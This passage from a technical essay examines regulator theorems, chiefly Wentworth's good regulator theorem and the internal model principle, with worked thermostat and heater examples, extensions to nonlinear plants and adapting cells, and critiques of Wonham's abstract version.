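Wentworth's theorem also requires the regulator to be exactly optimal. So it doesn't cover a regulator that confuses six heads with seven, even though that regulator makes a mistake only when λ is between 0.58 and 0.67, and then loses less than a tenth of a prize on average. Nayebi's later results allow for such small losses.

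Even when all the conditions hold, what "nothing else" rules out depends on what we include in S. If a task required knowing whether the third flip was heads, the count would not be enough. The theorem excludes this task because its outcome depends on something other than the bias. We could include the sequence of flips in S, but then M would have to store the sequence.

The theorem also does not specify how the memory is organised. Wentworth calls M isomorphic to the posterior, but this means only that the memory states and the posteriors pair off one to one. A device could store seven heads as "3" and eight heads as "10", as long as each count has a different code. Similar posteriors need not have similar codes, and no part of the memory has to correspond to a part of the system. The isomorphism between the two 24-hour clocks had to respect how each clock moves. Here, S stays fixed while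 the regulator learns about it, so the theorem cannot require M to copy the system's dynamics.

The theorem comes closest to requiring a world model when S describes the unknown effects of actions. Suppose that, instead of the coin, there are two levers, each with its own unknown probability of paying out, and X records five pulls of each. X again has 1,024 possible values. If the tasks offer choices between each lever and a range of known lotteries, M must store the number of successes for each lever, which gives 36 possible combinations. These two counts are exactly what one needs from the record to predict the result of pulling either lever.

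M holds only what varies with the evidence. The facts that a lever can pay out and that the levers don't wear out are the same after every observation, so the smallest memory doesn't store them. A regulator could represent these facts explicitly and calculate its choices, or it could look up its choices in a fixed table with 36 rows and a column for each task. The theorem permits both, because it requires the regulator to store the evidence that a predictor would need but not to contain the predictor.

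### Objections and replies

Some readers thought even the repaired theorem was nearly trivial. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that such results follow directly from the minimal map theorem, Wentworth's earlier result that the posterior is the smallest summary of X that keeps everything relevant to S. Wentworth agreed about the original theorem and wrote of the criticism, "at least somewhat endorse it even on my own version". The proof is short because the assumption about varied tasks already makes every difference between posteriors matter to some decision. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system therefore has to show that the system's tasks are that varied.

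The same post's more substantial point is that an agent with one fixed goal needs only to predict how much utility each policy will bring, which it can do without modelling the rest of the environment. On this view, there is no conflict with model-free reinforcement learning, in which programs learn the value of actions without learning to predict the next state. Wentworth's theorem is also compatible with model-free learning, since a single goal rarely satisfies the theorem's assumption about varied tasks.

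In a comment on Wentworth's post, TurnTrout objected that the original theorem's use of entropy was a serious flaw, since a regulator could count as good by reliably letting a city's streets fill with garbage. Another commenter answered that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular. Wentworth replied that one can choose the outcome variable so that low entropy coincides with high utility, for instance by attaching more random coin flips to worse outcomes. A third commenter found that this needs a correction, because the total entropy also includes the spread of the original outcomes. TurnTrout accepted that some such construction should work in Wentworth's setting, but thought that Conant and Ashby should have justified using entropy. Wentworth agreed that their proof does not cover the construction. The objection does not affect the version with the memory, which uses utility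 from the start.

Another reader was impressed that mathematics could support the claim that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. In this interpretation, X is the training data, M is the network's weights, and Y is the later inputs. Wentworth broadly agreed and expected the theorem to apply to most architectures in use, but added that each application would require carefully matching the network to the theorem's variables. The word "use" would also need care, since the theorem does not distinguish a network that calculates with its stored information from one that looks up a response.

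The commenter on Harwood's post who had asked for a practical example pointed out that a room thermostat regulates the temperature "without modelling or learning anything". Harwood replied that the aim was to understand agents and that low entropy is often necessary, though not sufficient, for reaching a goal.

The theorem still does not cover the thermostat when utility replaces entropy. In all these versions, the regulator acts on evidence that its own action cannot change, whereas a thermostat's next reading depends on what the furnace has just done. For systems that run continuously in time, Harwood referred the commenter to the internal model principle.

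## Francis and Wonham's principle for linear systems

The internal model principle does apply to feedback loops like the thermostat's. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, worked out what a controller in such a loop must contain to remove the error completely, even when the plant changes.

Francis and Wonham's theorem assumes that the plant, controller and exosystem are linear and that their equations do not change with time. In a linear system, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. The theorem also assumes that the loop is stable, that the error goes to zero, and that both remain true after small changes in the plant's parameters. Under these assumptions, the controller must use feedback of the regulated variable and contain, inside the feedback loop, a copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each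 regulated output.

For a single output, a little algebra is enough to prove this and to show which assumption does the work.

### Transfer functions and poles

Let y be the temperature of a room above the outdoor temperature, u the heat from the furnace, and a the rate at which the house loses heat, in units that keep the numbers simple. Then

dy/dt = u − a·y

Suppose the heat varies as e^(st) for some number s. Apart from any motion left over from the start, the temperature then varies as e^(st) too, so its rate of change is s·y, and the equation gives y = u/(s + a). The factor 1/(s + a), called the plant's transfer function, gives the plant's response to each such input. Constant heat corresponds to s = 0 and produces a temperature of u/a. Oscillations correspond to imaginary values of s, since sin 2t is a combination of e^(2it) and e^(−2it), where i is the square root of −1.

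A pole is a value of s at which a transfer function becomes infinite. This plant has one pole, at s = −a. A pole corresponds to a motion that the system can produce with no input, such as a warm house cooling as e^(−at) with the furnace off. The motion dies out if the pole's real part is negative and grows if it is positive. Constants and steady oscillations have poles with a real part of zero. A loop is stable if all its poles have negative real parts.

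A signal also has poles, which are the poles of the simplest exosystem that generates it. A constant setting has a pole at 0, and sin 2t has poles at 2i and −2i. A setting that rises at a steady rate has a double pole at 0, because its generator has to integrate twice.

Now let r be the setting and e = r − y the error. If the controller has transfer function C and the plant has transfer function P, then y = P·C·e, and therefore

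e = r / (1 + P·C)

The product P·C is the loop gain, the factor by which a signal grows or shrinks in one trip around the loop.

### A constant setting

Let a = 1 and let the setting be 1. A proportional controller with gain 9 supplies heat u = 9e. The loop gain at s = 0 is 9, so the error settles at 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A gain of 99 would leave an error of 0.01, and no finite gain would reduce it to zero.

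An integrator changes the heat at a rate equal to the error, so du/dt = e and C = 1/s. The heat can stop changing only when the error is zero, so if the loop settles, it settles with no error. It does settle for every positive a, because its poles, the roots of s² + as + 1, then have negative real parts. The controller does not use the value of a. In a house with a = 1, the heat settles at 1, and if someone opens a window and raises a to 1.25, the heat rises to 1.25.

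Feedforward can do equally well as long as nothing changes. A controller with no memory or dynamics can set the heat equal to the setting, u = 1, without measuring the room temperature. At a = 1 the error is zero, but at a = 1.25 the room settles at 0.8 and the error is 0.2. Perfect regulation alone therefore does not require a controller to contain a model, but a model becomes necessary when regulation must also be robust.

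Adding feedback to the feedforward rule doesn't remove the need for a model either. With u = r + 9e, the error is still zero at a = 1 and only about 0.024 at a = 1.25. Many people would accept an error that small in a thermostat, but the theorem is about errors of exactly zero.

The same premise determines where the model has to be. According to Żak's course handout *The Internal Model Principle* (not the essay of the same name), the error in a single loop with a given plant goes to zero if and only if the loop is stable and the poles of the setting are all among the poles of the controller and plant taken together. In a perfectly insulated house, a = 0 and the plant is an integrator, so a proportional controller with gain 9 leaves no error. If the insulation deteriorates slightly and a becomes 0.1, the error becomes 0.011. A pole in the plant moves when the plant changes, so a robust controller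 must itself contain the poles of the setting.

### An oscillating setting

Suppose the setting is sin 2t, which has a frequency of 2 in radians per unit of time. A controller that works is

C = 2s / (s² + 4)

The controller's poles are 2i and −2i, the same as the setting's. The poles of the loop are the roots of s³ + as² + 6s + 4a. All the roots of such a cubic have negative real parts if its coefficients are positive and the product of the middle two is larger than the last. Here 6a is larger than 4a for every positive a, so the loop is stable in any house that loses heat. The loop gain is infinite at 2i and −2i, so the error goes to zero.

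This controller obeys the differential equation u″ + 4u = 2e′. When the error stays at zero, this becomes u″ = −4u, and the heat keeps oscillating at frequency 2 with no input. To follow the setting exactly, the house needs heat of 2 cos 2t + a sin 2t, so the size and timing of the oscillation depend on a. Past errors have adjusted both, so the designer had to supply only the frequency.

A model of the wrong signal does not help. With a = 1, the integrator that worked perfectly for a constant setting leaves an error 1.24 times as large as the setting when the setting oscillates, which is worse than turning the controller off. The oscillator has zero gain at s = 0, so it does nothing about a constant setting.

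### Why the gain has to be infinite

The same argument applies to any component of the setting that oscillates forever at some frequency ω, with a constant as the special case ω = 0. In a stable loop, the component of the error at that frequency settles at r/(1 + P·C), evaluated at s = iω. This is zero only if P·C is infinite there, so either the plant or the controller must have a pole at iω. If only the plant has one, a small change to the plant can move the pole, and the error comes back. The controller must therefore have the pole, so it can generate the oscillation without input. It has to be able to do this because its only input is the error, and the plant still needs an oscillating input after the error has vanished.

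Feedback is necessary because without it u stays the same when the plant changes, so y changes and the error cannot remain zero.

Francis and Wonham's 1976 paper describes the internal model's purpose in similar terms. A pole of C is a zero of 1/(1 + P·C), and this zero cancels the pole of the incoming signal.

Wonham notes that a controller with a model needs only moderate gain on average, because the gain has to be infinite only at the exosystem's frequencies. But the controller is more complicated and usually needs an extra part to keep the loop stable.

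Żak's second example shows why. Let a = 2 and let the setting rise at one unit per unit of time. An integrator leaves a constant error of 2, because the setting has a double pole at 0 and the integrator has only a single pole there. The controller 1/s² has the double pole, but it makes the loop unstable, so the error oscillates more and more widely. Changing the controller to (s + 1)/s² keeps the double pole and stabilises the loop, and the error then goes to zero.

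Davison, working in parallel with Francis and Wonham in the mid-1970s, turned this division into a general design. One part, the servocompensator, receives the error and contains the copy of the exosystem. The other part stabilises the combination of plant and servocompensator. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen, in *On the Structure of Robust Controllers for Infinite-Dimensional Systems* (2013), proved that under certain conditions every robust controller splits in this way, even if the plant has infinitely many state variables, such as the temperatures at every point of a metal bar. Their proof requires an exosystem with finitely many frequencies and no repeated poles, so it does not cover a steadily rising setting.

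In *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, Laakkonen (2017) defines robustness as more than survival of small changes. A controller is robust in this stronger sense if it regulates every plant that it stabilises. In a single loop, a controller can meet this definition if and only if each signal in the assumed class is the sum of a part that dies out and a part that the controller can generate. The proof that the model is necessary uses only signals to be tracked, and Laakkonen warns that the condition may be stronger than necessary when the controller only has to reject disturbances.

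### One copy for each output

Two rooms have separate heaters, both with a setting of 1. At that temperature the rooms lose heat at rates a₁ and a₂, so the heaters must supply the same amounts. A single integrator that adds up both errors and sends the same heat to each room brings both errors to zero as long as a₁ = a₂. If a₁ = 1 and an open window raises a₂ to 1.25, no single level of heat suits both rooms. The integrator stops changing its output when the two errors add up to zero, which happens when the first room is 0.11 too warm and the second is 0.11 too cold. With two integrators, one for each room, both errors go to zero.

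The same holds for any exosystem. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen show that if there are p regulated outputs, each pole of the exosystem must occur at least p times in the controller. If forty rooms in a building must all follow one daily schedule, the controller needs forty copies of the schedule's dynamics, though one would be enough to represent the schedule. The number of copies depends on how many errors the controller must remove independently, so it doesn't measure how complicated the outside world is.

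### What the controller copies

In all these examples, the controller copies only the signal's generator. The plant's parameter a does not appear in 1/s or 2s/(s² + 4).

A copy may contain very little, as the integrator shows. The exosystem for a constant setting obeys dw/dt = 0, where w is its state, and an integrator with zero error obeys du/dt = 0. These equations match, so the integrator is a perfect model of constancy. It contains nothing about why the setting is constant, and its value alone does not reveal the setting, because the heat settles at *a* times the setting. A value of 1.25 could mean a setting of 1 in a draughty house or 1.25 in a less draughty one.

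A designer does need some knowledge of the plant to stabilise the loop. If the controller's output cooled the room instead of heating it, the integrator would push the temperature the wrong way. But choosing the right sign requires much less than building a predictor of the house into the controller.

Neuroscientists also use the term "internal model", often in a different sense. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, review evidence that brains contain forward models, which use a copy of a motor command to predict what the body will do or sense. In one experiment, people balanced a virtual upside-down pendulum through half-second blackouts of the display. In another, neurons in a monkey's cerebellum responded when a motor turned the monkey's head but not when the monkey turned it. If the motor added the same extra rotation to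 every voluntary movement, the neurons gradually stopped responding to the extra rotation too, as if a predictor had learned to expect it.

A forward model takes an action as input, so it is much closer to a world model in the AI sense. Bin and colleagues place forward models of the body outside the internal model principle because copies of the control signal drive them. Support for forward models comes from experiments and from the delays in the nervous system, which make feedback alone too slow for hitting a baseball or catching an insect in flight.

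### Nonlinear plants

The neat separation between the signal and the plant depends on linearity. Suppose the house loses heat faster than in proportion to its temperature, so that

dy/dt = u − a·y − b·y³

To follow sin 2t exactly, the room now needs heat of 2 cos 2t + a sin 2t + b sin³ 2t. The last term contains an oscillation at frequency 6, because sin³ 2t = (3 sin 2t − sin 6t)/4. The controller must generate this oscillation even though the exosystem doesn't, so it also needs poles at 6i and −6i. Bin and colleagues write that in the nonlinear theory, the controller contains a model of the input that keeps the error at zero. This input depends on the plant as well as the exosystem. An engineer could infer from the extra oscillator that the plant is nonlinear, but couldn't use it to predict how the plant would respond to other inputs.

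Bin and colleagues trace how researchers extended the principle to such plants. In the 1970s Francis and Wonham, among others, dealt with constant signals. In 1990 Isidori and Byrnes gave equations for the required input when the signals vary, but their design assumed an accurate model of the plant. Huang and Lin realised that a robust controller must also generate the extra frequencies. Generating them leads to a robust solution if the required input is a polynomial in the exosystem's state, as it is in the example. At first such results held only near an operating point. Later work widened the range and produced controllers that adjust to an exosystem whose parameters are uncertain.

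Small changes in the parameters of a linear plant alter the size and timing of the required input but not its frequencies, whereas a change in the form of a nonlinearity can introduce frequencies that the controller lacks. Bin and several coauthors have proved that no controller with finitely many state variables can guarantee zero error if the plant may change in arbitrary ways. In their review, they call the demand for zero error under such conditions unrealistic and recommend approximate designs. So the perfect robustness that the linear theorem assumes is sometimes impossible for nonlinear systems.

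### Cells that adapt

Living cells raise a different difficulty because they don't come divided into a plant and a controller. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) proves a version of the principle that needs no such division and does not assume robustness. It requires instead that the output react to sudden changes in the input before returning to its resting value. Without robustness or a substitute for it, a system whose output is always zero would count as regulating perfectly, even though it contains no model. Engineers usually try to avoid the reaction Sontag requires. A driver, for example, would prefer that cruise control keep the car's speed constant on a hill, but a cell often needs to detect a change before it adapts.

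More precisely, the current input must directly affect some derivative of the output in every state of the system. The theorem covers systems with one input and one output in which the input enters the equations linearly. It also requires two technical conditions that linear systems satisfy automatically. The exosystem must keep returning close to where it started, which allows constants and sine waves but rules out steadily rising signals. Under these conditions, a change of coordinates reveals a subsystem that receives only the output and can generate every input to which the system adapts.

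For linear systems the idea is a piece of polynomial division. Consider the thermostat with an integrator and a = 1, and let d be a disturbance that adds or removes heat. The transfer function from d to the temperature's deviation y from the setting is s/(s² + s + 1). It is zero at s = 0, so a constant disturbance has no lasting effect. Somebody who knew only this formula could divide s² + s + 1 by s, which gives s + 1 with a remainder of 1, and rewrite the relation as

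y = [1/(s + 1)] · (d − y/s)

The integrator 1/s has reappeared in a feedback path, although the formula did not say which part of the system was the controller.

The best-known application is to *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of nutrients. A rise in concentration changes the activity of its receptors. If the concentration then stays constant, the activity returns to its earlier level, and the bacterium is ready to detect another change. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, model how two enzymes restore the activity by adding methyl groups to the receptors and removing them. Their model adapts precisely over several orders of magnitude of concentration. Yi and colleagues had earlier identified the mechanism as integral feedback (recounted in *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations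 of protein level*). The methylation level stores the integral, and changes until activity returns to its resting level.

Sontag checks the theorem against a published model of the bacterium and finds that the sum of the bound and unbound receptors is an integrator, because it changes at a rate equal to the output. But Sontag remarks that applying the theorem here is pointless, since anyone with the equations can find the integrator directly. The theorem is more useful before the equations are known, when it can help biologists choose between candidate mechanisms. If cells adapt perfectly to constant inputs and meet the other conditions, a proposed mechanism with no integrator in any coordinates must be wrong.

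"In any coordinates" is an important qualification. Cells contain many circuits called incoherent feedforward loops, in which an input promotes an output directly and also inhibits it through a slower intermediate. With all constants set to 1, the simplest version in Bin and colleagues' review is

dx/dt = u − x  and  dy/dt = u/x − y

For any constant positive input u, the intermediate x settles at u and the output y settles at 1, so the output adapts perfectly. In these equations, y does not feed back into x. Yet if we define z = y − log x, then dz/dt = 1 − y, so z is the integral of the error. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) points out that one should generally expect such changes of coordinates for feedforward circuits that adapt. Here the internal model is z, a combination of two concentrations. No molecule corresponds to it, and the cell has no separate component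 that stores the input.

Other results tie the principle more closely to chemistry. *Noise in Biomolecular Systems* (2022) describes a proof by Gupta and Khammash that robust perfect adaptation in a reaction network implies integral action, provided that two reaction rates define the resting value. If the chemistry is deterministic, a single molecular species can act as the integrator. If reactions happen at random, the network needs at least two species, including a pair whose molecules destroy each other. The network produces one species of the pair at a fixed rate y₀ and the other at a rate equal to the output y. Each encounter removes one molecule of each, which leaves the difference between their numbers unchanged, so that difference integrates y₀ − y. Bioengineers have built this controller in living *E. coli*. In the abstract of a July 2026 lecture (ECC 2026, *Keynotes, Outreach and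 European Control Award Keynotes*), Khammash describes a "universal internal model principle" for biomolecular systems that covers both tracking and disturbance rejection.

All this concerns perfect adaptation, but *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. A later extension of Sontag's theorem covers approximate adaptation, with the weaker conclusion that the system must contain an approximate model of the input.

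### The price of an exact copy

The theorem allows the plant to vary but not the exosystem. Suppose the setting oscillates at a frequency of 2.1, while the controller is still 2s/(s² + 4) and a = 1. The error then settles into an oscillation 0.28 times as large as the setting. A proportional controller with gain 9, which has no model, would reduce it to 0.23 times. Multiplying the oscillator's gain by ten would reduce its error to about 0.02 times the setting, but part of that reduction would again come from high gain, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

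Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) criticize the whole approach for this problem in *Regulation without calibration*. Exact regulation requires an exact model, which somebody must calibrate to the real source of the signals. They point out that integral control, which most industrial controllers use, avoids the problem because the equation for a constant has no parameter to calibrate. The equation for a sine wave has one, the frequency. If the source is a physical pendulum, the internal model must be another pendulum with matching coefficients. If the source is a synapse in a living brain, its properties vary all the time, and it is not clear that correct parameter values exist.

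The usual remedy is adaptation, in which the controller estimates the parameters as it runs. Sepulchre and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because they think the history of control theory shows that adaptation reduces robustness. Wang, Gong and colleagues are more optimistic about adaptive methods in *Adaptive and Switching Internal Model Design* (2025). They treat stable plants whose equations are not known in advance. They keep the model of the signal but, unlike the classical design, put it outside the loop that stabilises the plant.

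Sepulchre and colleagues propose relaxing the controller's goal. A controller could aim to get certain events right, such as the moments when a neuron fires or a pendulum passes its lowest point, without matching the whole trajectory. They take encouragement from a 1995 experiment by Mainen and Sejnowski, in which the same neuron received the same current 25 times. When the current was constant, only the first few spikes lined up from trial to trial. When it fluctuated randomly, but in the same way each time, the neuron fired at nearly the same moments in every trial, even though the cell was as variable as before.

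Many different trajectories contain the same events, so a controller with this goal would not need an exact copy of the exosystem's continuous motion. Sepulchre and colleagues still expect it to need some internal model that generates the right events. They acknowledge that no theory of event regulation exists, so there is no theorem yet about what such a controller must contain.

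## The abstract version and its assumptions

Poles and transfer functions belong to linear systems, so Francis and Wonham's proof can't settle what other controllers must contain. Wonham (1976) proved a version for abstract automata, which are systems described only by a set of states and a rule for moving from each state to the next. In the 2018 note, Wonham restates it with plain sets and functions and divides the principle into two claims:

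- **Assertion 1:** error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model.
- **Assertion 2:** robust perfect regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model.

### A heater in a thin-walled shed

Consider a shed whose walls hold no heat, so that its temperature depends only on the current weather and heater setting. The weather w cycles through mild (0), cool (1) and cold (2). The heater has settings c = 0, 1 and 2, and the shed is comfortable when c = w. The controller receives only the error e = w − c. At each step it changes the setting to c + e + 1, with 3 counting as 0.

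Suppose the weather is cold and the heater is off, so w = 2 and c = 0. The error is 2, and the next setting is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, which counts as 0. By then the weather has turned mild, so 0 is the right setting, and the heater stays right from then on. Without the "+ 1", the controller would always choose the setting that suited the previous phase.

The theorem describes such a system with the following objects:

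- a set X of joint states, each of which gives the state of the exosystem, the plant and the controller together (in the shed, the nine pairs (w, c), since the shed itself stores nothing)
- an update α from X to X, here α(w, c) = (w + 1, c + e + 1)
- a projection γ that picks out the controller's state, here γ(w, c) = c
- a target set K of joint states with no error, here (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2)
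- the exosystem's own set of states E and its update α_E, here the three phases and the step from w to w + 1

### Four conditions

*Internal stability* means that the system settles down and then follows the exosystem. Formally, there is a one-to-one map i from E into X that respects both updates, so that α(i(w)) = i(α_E(w)). From every starting state, the system must enter A, the set of joint states in the image of i, within finitely many steps and stay there. In the shed, i(w) = (w, w), and one step is enough. To avoid technicalities, Wonham assumes that X is finite.

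*Perfect regulation* means that A lies inside K. The target set may also contain states that the system doesn't stay in. For example, a room that is heating up too fast passes through the right temperature but keeps warming.

*Error feedback* means that, within K, the controller's next state is a function of its present state. In symbols, if x and x′ are in K and γ(x) = γ(x′), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x′)). The controller is therefore autonomous while the error is zero. This fits the name, since a controller driven only by the error receives nothing from outside when there is no error. In the shed, e = 0 throughout K, so the rule c + e + 1 becomes c + 1.

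*Detectability* means that someone who knows α and γ, and can watch only the controller, can work out which state in A the system started from. In symbols, if x and x′ are in A and γ(αⁿ(x)) = γ(αⁿ(x′)) for every n ≥ 0, then x = x′. The shed meets this condition because a single look at the heater reveals the phase of the weather. Detectability would fail if the weather also had a wind direction that did not affect the heater.

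Harwood treats detectability as a guide to what should count as a separate state. If two states always produce the same behaviour in the controller, we can merge them and apply the theorem to what remains. Wonham similarly suggests replacing the exosystem with the part of it that the controller can observe. This is reasonable, but it may merge many states. If nothing outside the controller affects it, only one state is left, and the "model" is again the clock with a single position.

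The 1976 version also requires every controller state to occur somewhere in K, which Harwood prefers to read as a definition of the set of controller states. A controller may have other states that it uses only while recovering from an error, but the theorem does not apply to them.

### The proof

The theorem has three conclusions. The controller has its own update rule, this rule matches the exosystem's, and the match is one-to-one.

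The controller's rule α_C sends each controller state c to γ(α(x)), the controller state that comes next, where x is any joint state in K with γ(x) = c. There may be several such joint states, but by error feedback they all give the same next controller state. So α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K, and no other rule has this property.

To compare this rule with the exosystem's, let h(w) = γ(i(w)). This is the controller state that accompanies the exosystem state w once the system has settled. Since A lies inside K,

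h(α_E(w)) = γ(i(α_E(w))) = γ(α(i(w))) = α_C(γ(i(w))) = α_C(h(w))

The two ends of this chain are the test that the 24-hour and 12-hour clocks passed, so h is a homomorphism.

Finally, suppose that two states x and x′ in A have the same controller state. By error feedback, their next controller states are also the same. Both systems are still in A, and therefore in K, so we can repeat the argument for every later step. Thus x and x′ produce the same sequence of controller states forever, and by detectability they must be the same state. Since i is also one-to-one, h is one-to-one, and the controller contains an isomorphic copy of the exosystem. In the shed, h(w) = w and α_C(c) = c + 1.

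It follows that the controller needs at least as many states as the exosystem. This is a stronger requirement than that of the good regulator theorem, under which the two positions of a flood gate count as a model of a system with three states. A controller whose only state is the gate's position can't be autonomous while the gate is in the correct position. A controller that works by error feedback needs a third state to tell the two "open" phases apart.

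The rule α_C describes the controller only within K. In the shed, it leaves out the term e, which brings the heater back after a mistake. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood considers this a serious limitation for anyone interested in agents, since an agent that steers the world from bad states to good ones presumably needs a model of the bad ones too. The conditions also don't require the controller to affect the plant, so even two unconnected clocks can satisfy them.

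### Deriving feedback from robustness

Assertion 2 derives the error feedback that Assertion 1 assumes. Let F(w, p, c) be the controller's next state, which could in principle depend on the states of the exosystem, the plant and the controller. When the system is undisturbed and regulation is perfect, each exosystem state w corresponds to one plant state p(w) and one controller state c(w).

Now let the system's parameters vary. Wonham divides them into three independent groups. Changing the exosystem's parameters moves w to R(w), changing the plant's moves p(w) to S(p(w)), and changing the controller's moves c(w) to T(c(w)). If the system remains stable and perfectly regulated for all parameter values, then

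F(R(w), S(p(w)), T(c(w))) = T(c(α_E(w)))

Neither R nor S appears on the right-hand side. Wonham also assumes rich parameter perturbation, which means that as the parameters vary, R(w) takes every value in the exosystem's set of states and S(p(w)) takes every value in the plant's. So F can depend only on the controller's state, and the controller is autonomous whenever the system has settled, for every setting of the parameters. Wonham then obtains the internal model by the same argument as before.

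Rich parameter perturbation is a very strong assumption, because it implies that a single controller state can accompany every combination of exosystem state and plant state with perfect regulation. If K were fixed, all these combinations would have to be on target, and there would be nothing left to regulate. K must therefore change with the parameters too, for instance because a change in the plant alters which of its states count as correct.

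The equation also fits the standard linear example poorly. In the house with an integrator, opening a window changed the heat, which is the integrator's state, so a change in the plant changed the controller's state. In Wonham's equation, only a change in the controller's parameters can do that. According to Harwood, Wonham implies that the linear principle is a special case of the abstract one, but Harwood has not checked this, and it is far from obvious for Assertion 2.

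As in the linear theorem, the exosystem's law of motion never changes. Wonham notes that R commutes with α_E, which means that a perturbation only moves the exosystem onto a different trajectory of the same dynamics. He illustrates this with Mark Twain's memories of learning to pilot a Mississippi steamboat, in which Twain's teacher says that a pilot learns the river so well that "you can always steer by the shape that's in your head". The real river changes course, but Wonham says that any trajectory will do as the shape in the pilot's head, since they all obey the same dynamics. If the river began to obey different laws, the pilot would need a new model.

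Outside linear systems, the premise of Assertion 2 may be impossible to satisfy, because of the limit on finite controllers for nonlinear plants. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) finds this limit even in some very simple plants with one input and one output. For each of these plants, some controller works if the plant is exactly as the designer expects, but no smooth, finite controller still works after every small change to the plant. (A change is "small" here if it barely alters the values of the functions in the plant's equations, even if it alters their slopes a lot.) No such controller therefore meets the premise of Assertion 2 for these plants, though the assertion isn't false. The same paper finds that, for a class of nonlinear problems, a controller with a linear internal model can robustly remove chosen frequencies from the final error, which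 is less than removing the error altogether.

### What the controller is a model of

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) rebuild the abstract theorem to find out which assumptions it depends on. They also define "model" separately from the theorem. For autonomous systems, M models X if there is a map from the states of X onto the states of M that passes the clock test. "Onto" means every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X. A model in this sense is a homomorphic image, so it may leave out a great deal about X.

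They use four assumptions:

1. The exosystem runs by itself, the plant responds to the exosystem and the controller, and the controller responds only to the plant.
2. Wherever it starts, the full system eventually enters a set S* of states inside K and never leaves it.
3. Once the system is in S*, the controller's next state does not depend on its input from the plant.
4. Each exosystem state that occurs in S* occurs in exactly one state of S*.

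They prove from Assumptions 1 to 3 that the controller models the whole regulated system, including the plant and the controller itself. The proof is a few lines long. Projecting the states in S* onto their controller parts gives every controller state that occurs there. By Assumption 3, updating the full system and then projecting gives the same result as projecting and then updating the controller alone. Baltieri and colleagues regard this as the stronger result because it needs fewer assumptions than the version about the exosystem.

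But the conclusion is also much weaker, because the controller is part of the system it models. If the shed stands in a climate where it is always comfortable, and its "controller" is a lamp that blinks on and off, Assumptions 1 to 3 still hold. The lamp's two states are an image of the full system, because the full system includes the lamp, but they carry no information about the weather. Baltieri and colleagues call such cases trivial models, but their theorem does not exclude them.

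With Assumption 4, the controller is a model of the exosystem. If each exosystem state fits exactly one full state, it also fits exactly one controller state, which gives a map from the exosystem to the controller. Baltieri and colleagues call the assumption arguably the core of the traditional principle, but also "quite strong, and hard to motivate in practice". In Wonham's 2018 version, it is part of internal stability, because the map i gives each exosystem state exactly one joint state in A.

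This assumption is reasonable for stable linear loops. If two runs of the same loop receive the same outside signals but start in different states, the difference between them obeys the loop's equations with no input, so it dies out. In the house with an integrator, the heat settles at the same value for a given setting and plant, whatever its starting value. The assumption is much harder to justify for a controller with a long memory, which may be in many different states under the same weather, depending on its history.

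Suppose we add a blinking lamp to the shed's working controller. The controller now has six states, because each of its three settings can occur with the lamp on or off, while the weather still has three. Assumption 4 fails, and no map takes each phase of the weather to a single controller state. But anyone can still read the weather off the controller by ignoring the lamp.

Detectability explains why this works. If the full system's state is detectable, the last step of Wonham's proof applies to S* as well, so each controller state occurs in only one state of S*. The controller state therefore determines the full state, including the exosystem's. Without Assumption 4, the controller still contains a complete copy of the exosystem but may also contain extra detail. If it does, the weather is a model of the controller by Baltieri and colleagues' definition, because the weather is the simpler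 of the two. If Assumption 4 holds but detectability does not, the controller may have too little detail, such as a single state in the climate where the shed is always comfortable.

A reader of *The Internal Model Principle* noticed much the same gap. The essay concluded that the controller and the environment are isomorphic, and the reader asked whether several joint states could lead to the same next state. Harwood agreed that this part of the essay was sloppy. The conditions allow one environment state to occur with two different controller states, and Harwood suggested merging the controller states in that case, which is what ignoring the lamp does.

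Baltieri and colleagues also question the word "internal". They define a model as a map between two systems, so it is part of an engineer's description of those systems, not a mechanism inside the controller. The exosystem may also be part of the description. They quote Wonham, who in 1976 called the exosystem a "convenient fiction" for specifying which signals the controller has to deal with. They then show that an observer can interpret such a model as a set of beliefs about the system.

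### Noise and lingering errors

Assumption 3 is hard to meet in practice. Baltieri and colleagues point out that it fails when there is noise and the target includes a margin for error.

Suppose a room should stay between 64°F and 66°F, and random draughts and bursts of sunshine cool or warm it by half a degree at a time. The room is so well insulated that these effects last. If the controller ignores the thermometer while the room is within the margin, three draughts in a row will take the room from 65°F to 63.5°F. To prevent this, the controller has to react differently to 64.5°F and 65.5°F. Its next state then depends on the plant even though the room is on target, so the controller is not autonomous. A controller for this room can therefore satisfy Assumption 2 or Assumption 3, but not both. If the effect of each disturbance faded quickly, a wide enough margin might contain the noise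 without any reaction from the controller.

Redefining the terms doesn't help much. If we shrink the target to exactly 65°F, no controller can keep the room there. If we count the noise as part of the exosystem, the controller has to contain a copy of the noise and so predict every draught. Harwood similarly argues that a deterministic system running by itself cannot be isomorphic to one that contains randomness.

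Harwood notes that in many real control systems the error becomes small but never quite reaches zero, which is a difficulty even without noise. Take the integrator with a = 1, starting from a cold house with no heat and a setting of 1. After 20 units of time the error is at most about 0.00005, but it doesn't vanish for good at any finite time. It therefore keeps driving the integrator very slightly, and the controller becomes autonomous only in the limit.

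Treating such a small error as zero seems harmless in this example. Harwood suggests one could extend the theorem this way, replacing "autonomous" with "approximately autonomous", but doubts that the extension would work for every system. In a chaotic system, errors rounded to zero may grow until they matter. The extension also would not cover a controller that keeps correcting itself from observations while it stays on target.

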